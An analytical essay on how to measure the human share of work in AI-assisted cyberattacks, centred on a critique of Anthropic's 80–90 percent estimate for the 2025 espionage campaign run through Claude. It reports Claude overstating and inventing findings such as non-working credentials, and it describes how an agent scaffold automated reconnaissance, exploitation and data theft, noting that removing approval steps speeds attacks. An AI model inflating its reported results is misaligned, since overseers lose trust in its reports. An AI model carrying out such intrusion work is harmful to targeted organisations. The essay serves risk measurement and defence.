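# Measuring the Human Share of Effort in AI-Assisted Cyberattacks

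## What is being measured and why

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Within three months, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) repeated the estimate in the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risks whose advisory panel has members from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

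A reader could take such a percentage to mean that one person can now run many attacks at once, that attacks move too fast for defenders to stop, or that people with little training can carry them out. Each claim needs its own measurement, and those measurements depend on what the work of an attack consists of.

### The stages of an attack

An intrusion goes through a sequence of stages called the attack lifecycle. The attacker picks a target, gathers information about it (reconnaissance), gets into its network (initial access), moves through the network to the machines that matter, steals data, and uses that data by selling it, demanding a ransom or reading it for intelligence. Analysts divide the sequence differently. A widely used version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and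 colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, adapts this version to study what AI changes at each stage.

In organised cybercrime, different people have traditionally handled different stages of an attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described this market in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023). Initial access brokers collect ways into networks in bulk, check that they work, look up what each victim is worth and resell the best for thousands of dollars. The buyers are often affiliates, who work inside the network to steal or lock the data. Affiliates rent the locking software, called ransomware, from developers, who at one time took about 45 percent of the ransom. Other services then launder the cryptocurrency. A few gangs kept most of this work in-house. The group behind the Conti ransomware, for example, paid most of its operators a salary plus commission.

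The stages don't always happen in the order listed. According to the NCSC, most criminals gain access wherever they can, then decide which victims are worth pursuing. Spies start with an organisation whose information they want. In the 2025 campaign, humans chose the targets, and the group apparently passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

Some stages of an attack are much harder than others, which affects any attempt to measure AI's contribution. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, could take an expert months. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that such demands limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups, and that the main danger from AI is a sharp drop in the time and resources needed for the most demanding stages. On that view, automating a stage that was already quick and inexpensive changes little, however much of the total activity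 it makes up.

It is hard to predict which stages of an attack AI will make easier. Estimates collected for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) varied widely for the later stages. One argument was that AI adds little once an attacker is inside, because success then depends mostly on how the victim has set up its defences. The reply was that many smaller firms configure their defences so badly that help with navigating the network could make a large difference.

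Analysts who need finer detail than a handful of stages use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a "tactic" as the attacker's goal at a given moment and a "technique" as a way of reaching it. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud services, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The tactics include Initial Access, Lateral Movement and Exfiltration. Unlike the stages in Lockheed Martin's chain, they have no fixed order, and a single intrusion need not involve all of them. Most of the material comes from public incident reports, so behaviour that goes unreported may be missing.

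ATT&CK gives analysts a common vocabulary, but it does not measure work. MITRE's entry for the 2025 campaign lists each technique with a sentence on how the attackers used Claude for it. The entry does not record how long each technique took, so one that took seconds is listed the same way as one that took half a day. MITRE's tactics also leave out choosing whom to attack and laundering a ransom, where people have done much of their work.

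### Chatbots, agents and scaffolds

Someone who consults a chatbot during an attack gets advice but still has to type the commands, read the results and decide what to try next. An AI agent does those things itself. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent makes a plan, runs tools, reads the results and carries on.

The difference lies partly in the model and partly in the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it run many steps in a row. With a suitable scaffold, a model that could only have described a network scan can run one and act on the result. The scaffold in the 2025 campaign divided the operation into tasks, assigned them to several instances of Claude and tracked progress over several days. Attackers no longer have to write such software themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) points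 to free, downloadable frameworks that reproduce much of the same scaffolding.

Two studies from RAND, an American research institute, give a sense of how much this can matter. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) set security challenges for 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026, and gave half of them access to AI models. Hardly anyone completed the harder challenges, with or without AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on the user's computer. It solved each of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while a person did little more than deal with processes that had hung. The second study also used newer models, so the scaffold cannot account for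 all of the improvement.

The challenges were Capture the Flag (CTF) exercises, in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) points out that CTFs suit measurement because success is clearly defined and researchers can host them in a controlled environment. However, CTFs are narrower than attacks and vary enormously in difficulty. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI system that finished in the top 3 percent of a 2025 contest for high-school students but solved no challenges in a professional one.

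### Uplift and autonomy

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with other available tools. An uplift study estimates it by comparing the results of a group given access to a model with those of a group denied access. The comparison with other tools is easy to overlook. Anthropic, for instance, defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. This definition doesn't specify what the actor would have used instead, and criminals could already rent ransomware and buy stolen passwords. There is also no agreement on how much uplift is a lot. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for setting its danger threshold at "material uplift" without giving a quantity.

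Autonomy is the extent to which an AI system chooses and carries out steps without human direction. *CAI Fluency* (2025) separates automation, where a system executes predefined tasks, from autonomy, where it adapts to what it finds. It also sets out a scale modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. At Level 0 people use no tools, at Level 2 an AI assists while people execute, and at Level 5 an AI would handle every task in all conditions without human help. WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive programs of 2017, spread from machine to machine by themselves but contained no AI, so by this definition they were automated but not autonomous.

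AI can provide uplift with almost no autonomy. On the easiest of the RAND trial's attack chains, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it, and they carried out the steps themselves. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, so this figure is better treated as an illustration than as a finding. An agent can also be highly autonomous and provide little uplift. In the experiments behind *Beyond Automation* (2026), an agent working alone on a test network never gained a foothold on any internal machine, so its owner got no further into the internal network than someone with a free scanning tool.

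Researchers who distinguish uplift to human attackers from autonomous attack still blur the two when they measure them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats them as separate risks but quantifies uplift using agents working alone on CTF challenges. The resulting scores measure what an agent can do by itself, but not how much it improves a person's performance. That improvement could be large for a novice and close to zero for an expert who would have solved the same challenges anyway.

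### Three measures

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "throughput uplift" (more and faster attacks) from "capability uplift" (more people able to launch sophisticated attacks). The first two measures below concern throughput, and the third concerns capability.

The human share is the fraction of an attack's work done by people, and analysts use it to judge how many attacks one person can run. An operator who only has to approve a few steps can manage several campaigns at once. In the 2025 case, Claude worked on multiple targets in parallel while people stepped in at decision points, where the attack could not continue until a person approved or chose the next step. These decisions may limit an attacker more than their small share of the hours suggests, because someone has to be available to make them. The human share also depends on whether one counts hours, actions, decisions or the hours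 people would have needed without AI, and the same attack can score very differently on each measure.

Campaign compression is the time a campaign would have taken without AI divided by the time it took with AI. It matters because a faster campaign leaves defenders less time to respond. Nobody runs the same intrusion twice, so the time without AI is nearly always a guess. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that there is no comparable human-paced baseline and no common measure of tempo for attack and defence. Defenders are also getting faster. The AI company Hugging Face reported that AI help cut its reconstruction of an incident from days to hours. How much a faster campaign hurts defenders therefore depends on how much faster their response has become.

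Operator skill required is the least expertise a person needs to complete a given attack with a given AI system. It matters for estimating how many people could attack, since there are far more novices than experts. Sperisen and colleagues say their challenges required only the ability to install Claude Code, and Anthropic goes further with the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Skill still seems to help, though. In the contest studied in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, experts gave the AI more detailed instructions and got better outcomes, while poor prompts from novices led to errors and failed tasks. The minimum skill required can fall while experts keep their advantage. That minimum was already falling before AI agents existed, because attackers could rent ransomware, as the NCSC described in 2023.

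### Where the evidence comes from

Incident reports from AI developers describe real attacks in detail, but each developer sees only what happened on its own models and chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical ones. A developer's records of banned accounts cover more people than incident reports do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), for example, sorts a year of Anthropic's investigations by ATT&CK technique. But such records leave out everyone the developer failed to catch.

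Aggregate statistics cover many more intrusions but cannot easily separate AI from other causes. In *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) reports that the median time between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to access sellers installing the buyers' tools in advance, and does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

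Randomised trials can isolate the effect of AI, but models change faster than researchers can run the trials. RAND published its trial in May 2026, and by then agents could already solve the challenges its participants had failed to solve. Automated tests are quicker to run. They test agents on CTFs or on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks from start to finish. The UK's AI Security Institute summarises some of its results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, as Help Net Security reported in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The main weakness of automated tests is that there is usually no defender who might notice the attack and shut it down.

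## Definitions and arithmetic of the human share

Incident reports, trials and automated tests count work in different ways, so a figure such as "15 percent human" is meaningless unless it specifies what is being counted. A hypothetical campaign shows how much the percentage can vary with that choice.

### Four ways to count the same campaign

Suppose a campaign takes a person 100 hours without AI. With AI, the person still does 15 hours of that work, and the AI does the other 85 hours' worth ten times faster, in 8.5 hours. If the two take turns, the campaign lasts 23.5 hours. Campaign compression is 100/23.5, or about 4.3.

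The human share is 15 percent if measured in the hours people would have needed, and 15/23.5, or 64 percent, if measured in elapsed time. The elapsed-time share also rises as the AI gets faster, even though the person does the same work. An AI that worked a hundred times faster than a person would finish its part in under an hour, and the human share of elapsed time would rise to 95 percent.

Counting actions gives another figure. If the AI runs 4,950 commands and the person types 50, the campaign is 1 percent human. This number depends heavily on what counts as one action in the log, since an agent can run a hundred commands separately or put them in a single script. An agent that keeps retrying a failing step also lowers the human share without making progress.

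Decisions are harder to count, because someone has to choose which ones matter. If every choice of the next command counts as a decision, people again make about 1 percent of them. If only decision points count, people make all of them by definition. An analyst might instead list the 20 choices that most affected the outcome, such as which organisation to attack and when to stop, and find that people made 12 of them.

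| Unit | People | AI | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours people would have needed | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| Elapsed hours | 15 | 8.5 | 64% |
| Actions | 50 | 4,950 | 1% |
| Main decisions | 12 | 8 | 60% |

The hours people would have needed without AI are the most useful unit for most questions about what AI adds, but they are also the hardest to observe. Logs can show elapsed time and actions (for the 2025 espionage campaign, minutes of human time and hours of Claude's). They don't record how long a person would have taken to do the AI's part, so someone has to estimate it.

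AI developers face the same problem with their danger thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects several. Magic, which builds AI for programming, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. An early OpenAI framework proposed a threshold, later dropped, of more than a twofold time saving on key cyber tasks. Meta's framework refers to vulnerabilities that would take expert teams a month or more to find. Labour in the 100-hour campaign falls by a factor of 6.7, which exceeds OpenAI's old threshold but misses Magic's if labour is the only cost. Whether the campaign meets Meta's depends on what work the 85 hours included.

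### A ceiling on speed

Let h be the human share of the original work and s the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. Take the original duration as 1. With AI, the human part still takes h and the rest takes (1 − h)/s, so:

compression = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that benefit only partly from extra processors. However large s becomes, the human part still takes h, so compression cannot exceed 1/h. For the example campaign, the ceiling is 1/0.15, or about 6.7. Past a certain point, faster models barely shorten the campaign. An AI ten times faster than a person gives a compression of 4.3, one a hundred times faster gives 6.3, and one a thousand times faster gives 6.6.

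The formula assumes that one person and the AI take turns. If they could work side by side throughout, the campaign would take 15 hours, the shortest time possible with one person. Two people who split the 15 hours between them could finish sooner.

Waiting has the opposite effect, and I'd expect it to matter more in practice.

Suppose the AI stops for approval at four decision points and the operator takes five hours to answer each time. The campaign then lasts 43.5 hours and compression falls to 2.3. Waiting accounts for 20 of those hours, while even an infinitely fast AI would save only the 8.5 hours its work takes. An attacker in this position gains more by removing the approvals than by getting a faster model.

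### Campaigns per operator

The number of campaigns one person can run depends on human hours per campaign. Elapsed time hardly matters, provided the AI can work on one campaign while the person works on another. If each campaign takes 100 hours of combined human and AI effort, an operator with 100 hours can run five campaigns at a human share of 20 percent and ten at 10 percent. The operator's leverage is 1/h, where h is the human share expressed as a fraction.

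Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90 percent AI work therefore implies a leverage between 5 and 10, if work is measured in the hours people would have needed. Small errors in the estimate matter most when the human share is small. Going from 90 to 80 percent human raises leverage only from 1.1 to 1.25, while going from 2 to 1 percent doubles it. Compression is less sensitive than leverage. With an AI ten times faster than a person, going from 20 to 10 percent human raises compression from 3.6 to 5.3.

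For this calculation, h has to include work that did not exist before AI, such as writing instructions and checking results, which is easy to miss. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) discusses XBOW, an AI system that tests software for security flaws. XBOW reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where companies pay for reports of such flaws. Its maker advertised it as needing no human input, but the company's security team reviewed its approximately 1,060 findings before submitting them. At fifteen minutes each (a guess), the reviews would have taken 265 hours.

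In the example campaign, five hours of checking would raise the human hours to 20 and cut leverage from 6.7 to 5, although the AI would still do 85 percent of the original work. An attacker has no HackerOne policy to satisfy and might skip the checking, but would probably fail more often as a result.

### Counting the failures

Suppose the person working alone succeeds in 40 percent of campaigns. Each success then takes 100/0.4 = 250 human hours. If campaigns with AI succeed only 10 percent of the time, each success takes 15/0.1 = 150 human hours. AI therefore cuts labour by 85 percent per attempt but only 40 percent per success. Elapsed time per success falls only from 250 hours to 235. If campaigns with AI succeeded less than 6 percent of the time, the attacker would need less labour per success without AI.

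These figures assume that a failed campaign takes as long as a successful one. Many attacks fail early, which reduces the time spent on failed campaigns both with and without AI.

Modest losses at each step of an attack can greatly reduce its overall chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. In an attack with five equally difficult steps, lowering the chance at each step from 83 to 63 percent lowers the overall chance from about 40 to 10 percent.

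AI can also raise the success rate. By that study's estimates, the best AI of late 2025 did so in seven of nine attack scenarios. If success in the example rose from 40 to 60 percent, human hours per success would fall from 250 to 25. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models both effects. In its model, AI raises success rates in the less demanding tiers of attack, but it also draws less skilled people towards elite intrusions, where most of them fail. The average success rate of AI-assisted attacks could therefore fall even while AI helps the people who were already attacking.

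A human share is hard to interpret without a success rate. Some tests of AI agents address this by limiting the number of human interventions and measuring success within that limit.

### Which hours are left

Suppose 10 of the original 100 hours need an expert, and the other 90 need only patience and basic training. If the AI takes over 85 of the routine hours, the 15 that remain include all 10 expert hours. The human share is then 15 percent, but the campaign still needs as much expert time as before.

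If the AI instead takes over only the ten expert hours, the human share is 90 percent and the campaign looks barely automated, yet a patient novice could run it. This second case is probably more worrying because it increases the number of possible attackers. The human share measures labour, and the skill an operator needs can change independently of it.

The hours left to people may often be the ones that need expertise. In the tools Mayoral-Vilches reviewed, people still handled unusual cases, judged how serious a flaw was and set the overall strategy. But he was writing in 2025 about tools for security testing, and AI does not always leave the difficult part to people. The novices in RAND's trial struggled with challenges that a newer agent later solved almost unaided.

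Identifying which hours matter means knowing where attackers' effort goes. Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google to assess 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds intrusion. For each phase of an attack, the experts estimated how many days a median-skilled Google security expert would need to replicate it without AI, and how much money it would take. The researchers converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any phase that needs at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources.

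Weaponization (preparing the malicious code) was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took about 36 percent of resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19 percent. Installation took 3 percent.

Amdahl's law also applies to the resources an attack needs. If AI eliminated the resources needed for weaponization and changed nothing else, the average attack would still need 64 percent of its original resources, so AI could reduce the total by a factor of at most 1.6. The limit would be 2.8 if AI eliminated the resources needed for everything except weaponization.

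A single attack can change the averages substantially. The final phase, in which attackers carry out their objective, took 17.6 percent of resources with SolarWinds in the sample and 11 percent without it. The cost estimates are also based on a skilled expert working throughout, so they don't show which phases a novice could not complete. Attackers will also change their methods as some phases require fewer resources. Rodriguez and colleagues expect this and propose tracking costs with a regularly updated "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation.

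### Levels of autonomy

Several researchers describe autonomy with levels instead of percentages. Mayoral-Vilches defines six, much like those in *CAI Fluency*, based on how much of the planning, scanning, exploiting and fixing an AI system does by itself. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, define four, based on when a person must approve an action. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI agents could undermine civilian control, defines five, ranging from agents that only make recommendations to agents that change how other agents receive authority.

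If a person has to approve a few critical steps in the 100-hour campaign, it lands roughly in the middle of each scale:

| Scheme | Lowest level | Highest level | Example campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches | 0: a person works without tools | 5: AI does everything, in all conditions | 3 at most |
| Shahriar and colleagues | 0: AI only recommends | 3: AI works from start to finish with little or no human intervention | 2 |
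| *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* | A0: AI only recommends | A4: AI reshapes workflows and the authority of other agents | A2 |

An autonomy level describes how someone has set up a system rather than what the system can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can make a capable agent stop regularly for feedback or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. Shahriar and colleagues likewise note that a copilot and a fully autonomous agent may use the same model. An attacker could therefore move up a level by deleting an approval step. This would reduce the human share, but the attack might fail more often.

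A single scale also combines factors that can vary separately. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* lists five: how long a task lasts, how many kinds of action are available, how open the environment is, how much authority the agent has, and whether it can create further agents.

Self-spreading worms show that an attack can have a low human share without using AI. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The plant's computers had no outside connection, so Stuxnet's makers had to write all of its behaviour into the code in advance. Once it was inside, the human share was close to zero in elapsed time, actions and decisions, although it used no AI. An analyst who took a low human share as a sign of advanced AI would rank Stuxnet above the 2025 espionage campaign.

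Most of the human work on a worm happens before launch. If the count starts with development, people did nearly all the work on Stuxnet. Any report of a human share must therefore state when the count starts as well as the unit.

Researchers disagree about whether a worm is autonomous. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, says it is, because he defines an autonomous system as one that pursues its goal without direct or real-time human control, whatever technology it uses. This definition suits his purpose, since the law deals mainly with a system's effects. Mayoral-Vilches and *CAI Fluency* would call a worm automated rather than autonomous, because it does not adapt.

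*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) avoids the dispute by treating autonomy and adaptation as separate dimensions. A worm scores high on autonomy and low on adaptation. Adaptation seems more important for judging what AI adds to an attack, because a worm that relies on one flaw stops spreading once defenders fix it, while an agent can look for another way in.

### From work to risk

None of these measures is a measure of risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, led by the research group SaferAI, breaks the expected annual damage from one type of attack into four factors:

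risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The human share mainly helps estimate attempts per attacker, operator skill required helps estimate the number of attackers, and campaign compression mostly helps estimate the chance of success. None of the three measures helps much in estimating harm per success. Rodriguez and colleagues' cost estimates are relevant to attempts per attacker, and also to the number of attackers where expense has kept people out.

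In the example, an operator who uses all the time AI frees up makes 6.7 times as many attempts, each with a quarter of the original chance of success. If the number of attackers and the harm per successful attack stay the same, risk rises by a factor of about 1.7 (6.7 × 0.25), rather than the 6.7 expected from the human share alone.

The SaferAI study estimated each factor with and without AI for nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. It defines "volume uplift" as the growth in attackers multiplied by attempts per attacker. This helps a defender estimate how many attacks to expect, but it doesn't show whether the increase comes from existing attackers doing more or from new people joining in.

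The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any scenario. The reasons given were that more attempts raise the risk of detection by police and that attackers lack the infrastructure to run them. If so, leverage of 6.7 is an upper limit that few operators would reach. An operator in the example who only doubled the number of attempts would have half as many successes as before.

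This result deserves limited weight, however. Human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the others, the researchers used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to play five different cybersecurity experts. Where they could compare the two, the model's estimates of quantities, including attempts per attacker, were up to 70 percent below the human ones. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

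The study also looked for signs that AI lets attackers move on to larger victims, which would raise the harm per successful attack. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed evidence for attacks on infrastructure.

The decomposition becomes less useful as the human share approaches zero. Leverage of 1/h then grows without bound, and something other than people's time, such as computing power or money, has to limit the number of attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats extra AI-enabled attacks as a fraction of the existing number, but cautions that full autonomy could break this assumption because a single attacker could launch orders of magnitude more attempts. The volume of attacks might then depend more on AI's capabilities than on the number of attackers.

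## The 2025 espionage campaign said to be 80 to 90 percent AI-run

The best-known estimate of the human share of a real attack is Anthropic's figure for the espionage campaign it reported in November 2025. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and named the group behind it GTG-1002. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts and notified the affected organisations. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports as many as four.

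Anthropic published the 80 to 90 percent figure along with a description of what people did in the campaign and some timings, so readers can check the three against each other.

### What people did at each stage

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. The attackers' scaffold, which Anthropic calls their framework, moved the work from one phase to the next and paused at certain points for human input.

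| Phase | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Very little | Built the framework and chose the targets |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems in parallel | Reviewed the results |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws and tested whether they were usable | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Moving through the network | Collected and tested credentials | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
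| Collecting data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Documentation and handoff | Wrote records of the whole attack | Apparently passed access to other teams |

Anthropic's estimate of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign" appears in its shorter announcement but not in the full report. "Campaign" here probably means the work against one target, since operators started each campaign by entering a target. Across 30 targets, that would be at most 120 to 180 decisions. The real total was probably lower, because attempts that failed early never reached the later decisions.

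Some of these interventions were more than approvals. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that operators typed messages such as "Yes, continue", but also asked Claude whether it was sure about something that didn't look right.

Anthropic's later description gives people a slightly larger role. The November report lists downloading a stolen database among Claude's autonomous actions, but Guru and colleagues, who gave the campaign the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, describe the final extraction of data as human-directed.

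### How Anthropic reached the figure

In the full report, Anthropic says its analysis of "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" confirms that the AI did about 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work. The report does not define a unit of tactical work, give a formula, or explain the range, which could be a margin of error, the variation between targets, or a round guess.

The next paragraph of the report puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". That figure and the AI's 80 to 90 percent of tactical work add up to 100 percent only if all the effort was tactical. If tactical work made up 80 percent of the total and people did all the non-tactical work, an AI that did 85 percent of the tactical work would have done 68 percent of the total, leaving 32 percent for people.

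The evidence Anthropic cites is good support for a weaker claim, that Claude worked by itself for long stretches. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, which nobody could type by hand. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out as text, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. But an ordinary script can also make several requests per second, and neither fact shows whether AI did 80 percent of the work or 95 percent.

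Counting requests would give a human share much smaller than 10 percent. Even if a campaign took only 1,000 requests and people stepped in six times, the human share would be 0.6 percent. Request rates are also easy to get wrong. Anthropic's announcement originally gave the peak as thousands of requests per second, and the company corrected this a day later.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave Congress two further versions of the figure in December 2025. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In his spoken statement, Graham said the group had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work that previously required humans, which sounds like a share of the hours people would have needed. His written statement used a share of tasks instead. It said Claude automated 80 to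 90 percent of the campaign's tasks, and operators reviewed its output and directed it in the rest.

Graham also offered a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. One manager in a group of eleven is 9 percent of the headcount, so this estimate fits the 90 percent end of Anthropic's range. At the 80 percent end, the operator and Claude would together have done the work of only five people. Anthropic refers to "operators" in the plural elsewhere, so the number of people involved is also unclear.

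### The share of time in Anthropic's own tables

The full report gives timings for two examples, one of finding and exploiting a flaw and one of extracting a database. The human shares below follow from those timings.

| Example | Claude's time | Human time | Human share, full range | Human share, matched ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14% | 3–4% |
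| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14% | 4–5% |

The full range comes from pairing the slowest person with Claude's fastest run, and the fastest person with its slowest run. The last column pairs short reviews with short runs and long reviews with long runs, which seems more realistic because a longer run usually produces more to review. By that measure, people accounted for 3 to 5 percent of the time, well below the 10 to 20 percent of total effort that Anthropic reports.

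At the upper end, Claude worked for ten hours and people worked for 30 minutes across the two examples. People would have had to work 67 minutes to account for 10 percent of the total time, or two and a half hours to account for 20 percent.

Measuring the work in the hours people would have needed to do it widens the gap. If Claude worked ten times faster than a person, its ten hours of work would have taken a person 100 hours, and the operator's 30 minutes would be about half of one percent of the total.

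Counting the actions Anthropic lists gives a human share between 10 and 20 percent, consistent with the 80 to 90 percent figure for AI. The first example lists 14 actions by Claude and two by people (reviewing the findings and approving exploitation), for a human share of 12.5 percent. The second lists nine by Claude and two by people, or 18 percent. The match may be a coincidence, but it fits Graham's written description of the figure as a share of tasks.

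If Anthropic counted something like this, grouping the actions differently would have changed the result. The first example sorts Claude's 14 actions into five numbered tasks, and counting tasks instead of actions would raise the human share to two in seven, or 29 percent.

The examples may be unrepresentative. Each contains one decision point, whereas a full campaign had perhaps four to six, and the other decisions could have taken longer. The examples also describe successful attempts, but most attempts failed. Failed attempts would raise the overall human share if operators tried to rescue them, and lower it if operators gave up quickly.

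None of these calculations includes time spent waiting for the operators. Klein said the group mostly worked "9am to 6pm like a standard bureaucrat" and took weekends off, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. An approval request made at 6pm on a Friday would have waited 63 hours. The operators may therefore have affected the campaign's pace far more than 30 minutes of reviewing suggests.

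### Work that the figure may leave out

Anthropic could see what the group did with Claude but had much less insight into what its members did elsewhere, so several kinds of human work fall mostly or entirely outside its records.

The largest piece of human work was probably building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and was "human intensive". The tools Claude used were mostly free and widely available, but people had to connect them to Claude, set up servers and make sure each step ran correctly. After that, an operator entered a target and clicked a button.

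How much this adds depends on how often the group used the framework. Suppose it took 400 hours to build, which is a guess. That comes to 13 hours per target if the group used it on 30 targets, more than Claude's time in both examples combined, but only 80 minutes per target if it used it on 300. The human share of a first campaign could therefore be high even if later ones needed very little human work. A group that starts from a free framework may skip most of the initial work.

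Choosing a target also takes more work than typing its name, because someone first had to decide which companies and agencies held information worth the risk. For a state intelligence service, that decision may involve many people who take no part in the attack itself. The group also had to maintain its many accounts and the network infrastructure it used to hide its activity, in which Graham said it had invested significant resources.

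At the other end, teams apparently took over the group's access, but Anthropic does not report how many people they included or whether they used AI. If ten analysts then spent a month reading the stolen material, their hours would far exceed all those in the two tables. Whether to include them depends on the question. A defender who wants to know how fast an intrusion can happen can leave them out, but an estimate of how many targets a spy agency can exploit at once has to include their hours.

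These omissions all make the published human share too low for the whole operation, but it could still be accurate for the intrusions alone, which is roughly what "tactical work" suggests.

### What invented findings cost the operators

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic concluded that the operators had to check every result carefully, and Graham told Congress that the extra time this took made the operation less effective.

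An operator who reviewed six hours of Claude's work in 20 minutes had little time for careful validation, just over three minutes for each hour of work. If Claude had reported 60 stolen passwords and a person had spent two minutes testing each one, the extra two hours would have raised the human share of the time in the database example from 5 percent to 28 percent.

The operators could have avoided much of that work, because software can test whether a password works. Claude itself tested credentials during the campaign. Checking whether a document is secret or a system is important is much harder to automate, because it requires someone who knows the subject, and the model that made a mistake can't be relied on to catch it.

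Wasted machine time matters less. If a quarter of Claude's six hours had produced nothing usable, the human share of the useful time would rise only from 5 to 7 percent. False findings matter mainly because they take up human attention, including the attention needed to confirm true findings.

Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude's exaggerations were "what required the human review". Some of the human share was therefore quality control, which should shrink as models become more accurate. Other decisions would remain. A spy agency might want a person to approve breaking into a foreign ministry however reliable the model is, because discovery could have serious political consequences. Anthropic's figure combines both kinds of work, so it gives little indication of how far the human share could fall with a better model.

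### Objections from outside researchers

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90 percent figure hard to believe and thought existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient.

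Anthropic agrees that the tools were common and that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. The best argument that the campaign was new is that AI coordinated the attacks. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial but that the extent to which the AI directed them was alarming. Guru and colleagues add that Claude adapted when it encountered unexpected systems, which a fixed script could not do.

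This reply answers Beaumont's point about novelty but not Mitrokotsa's comparison with scripts. Attackers automated scanning long before language models existed. Suppose scripts could have done half of the 85 percent of the work that Claude did. People would then have had to do 57.5 percent of the work without AI and 15 percent with it. Claude would have cut human labour by a factor of 3.8, compared with 6.7 if people would otherwise have done everything by hand.

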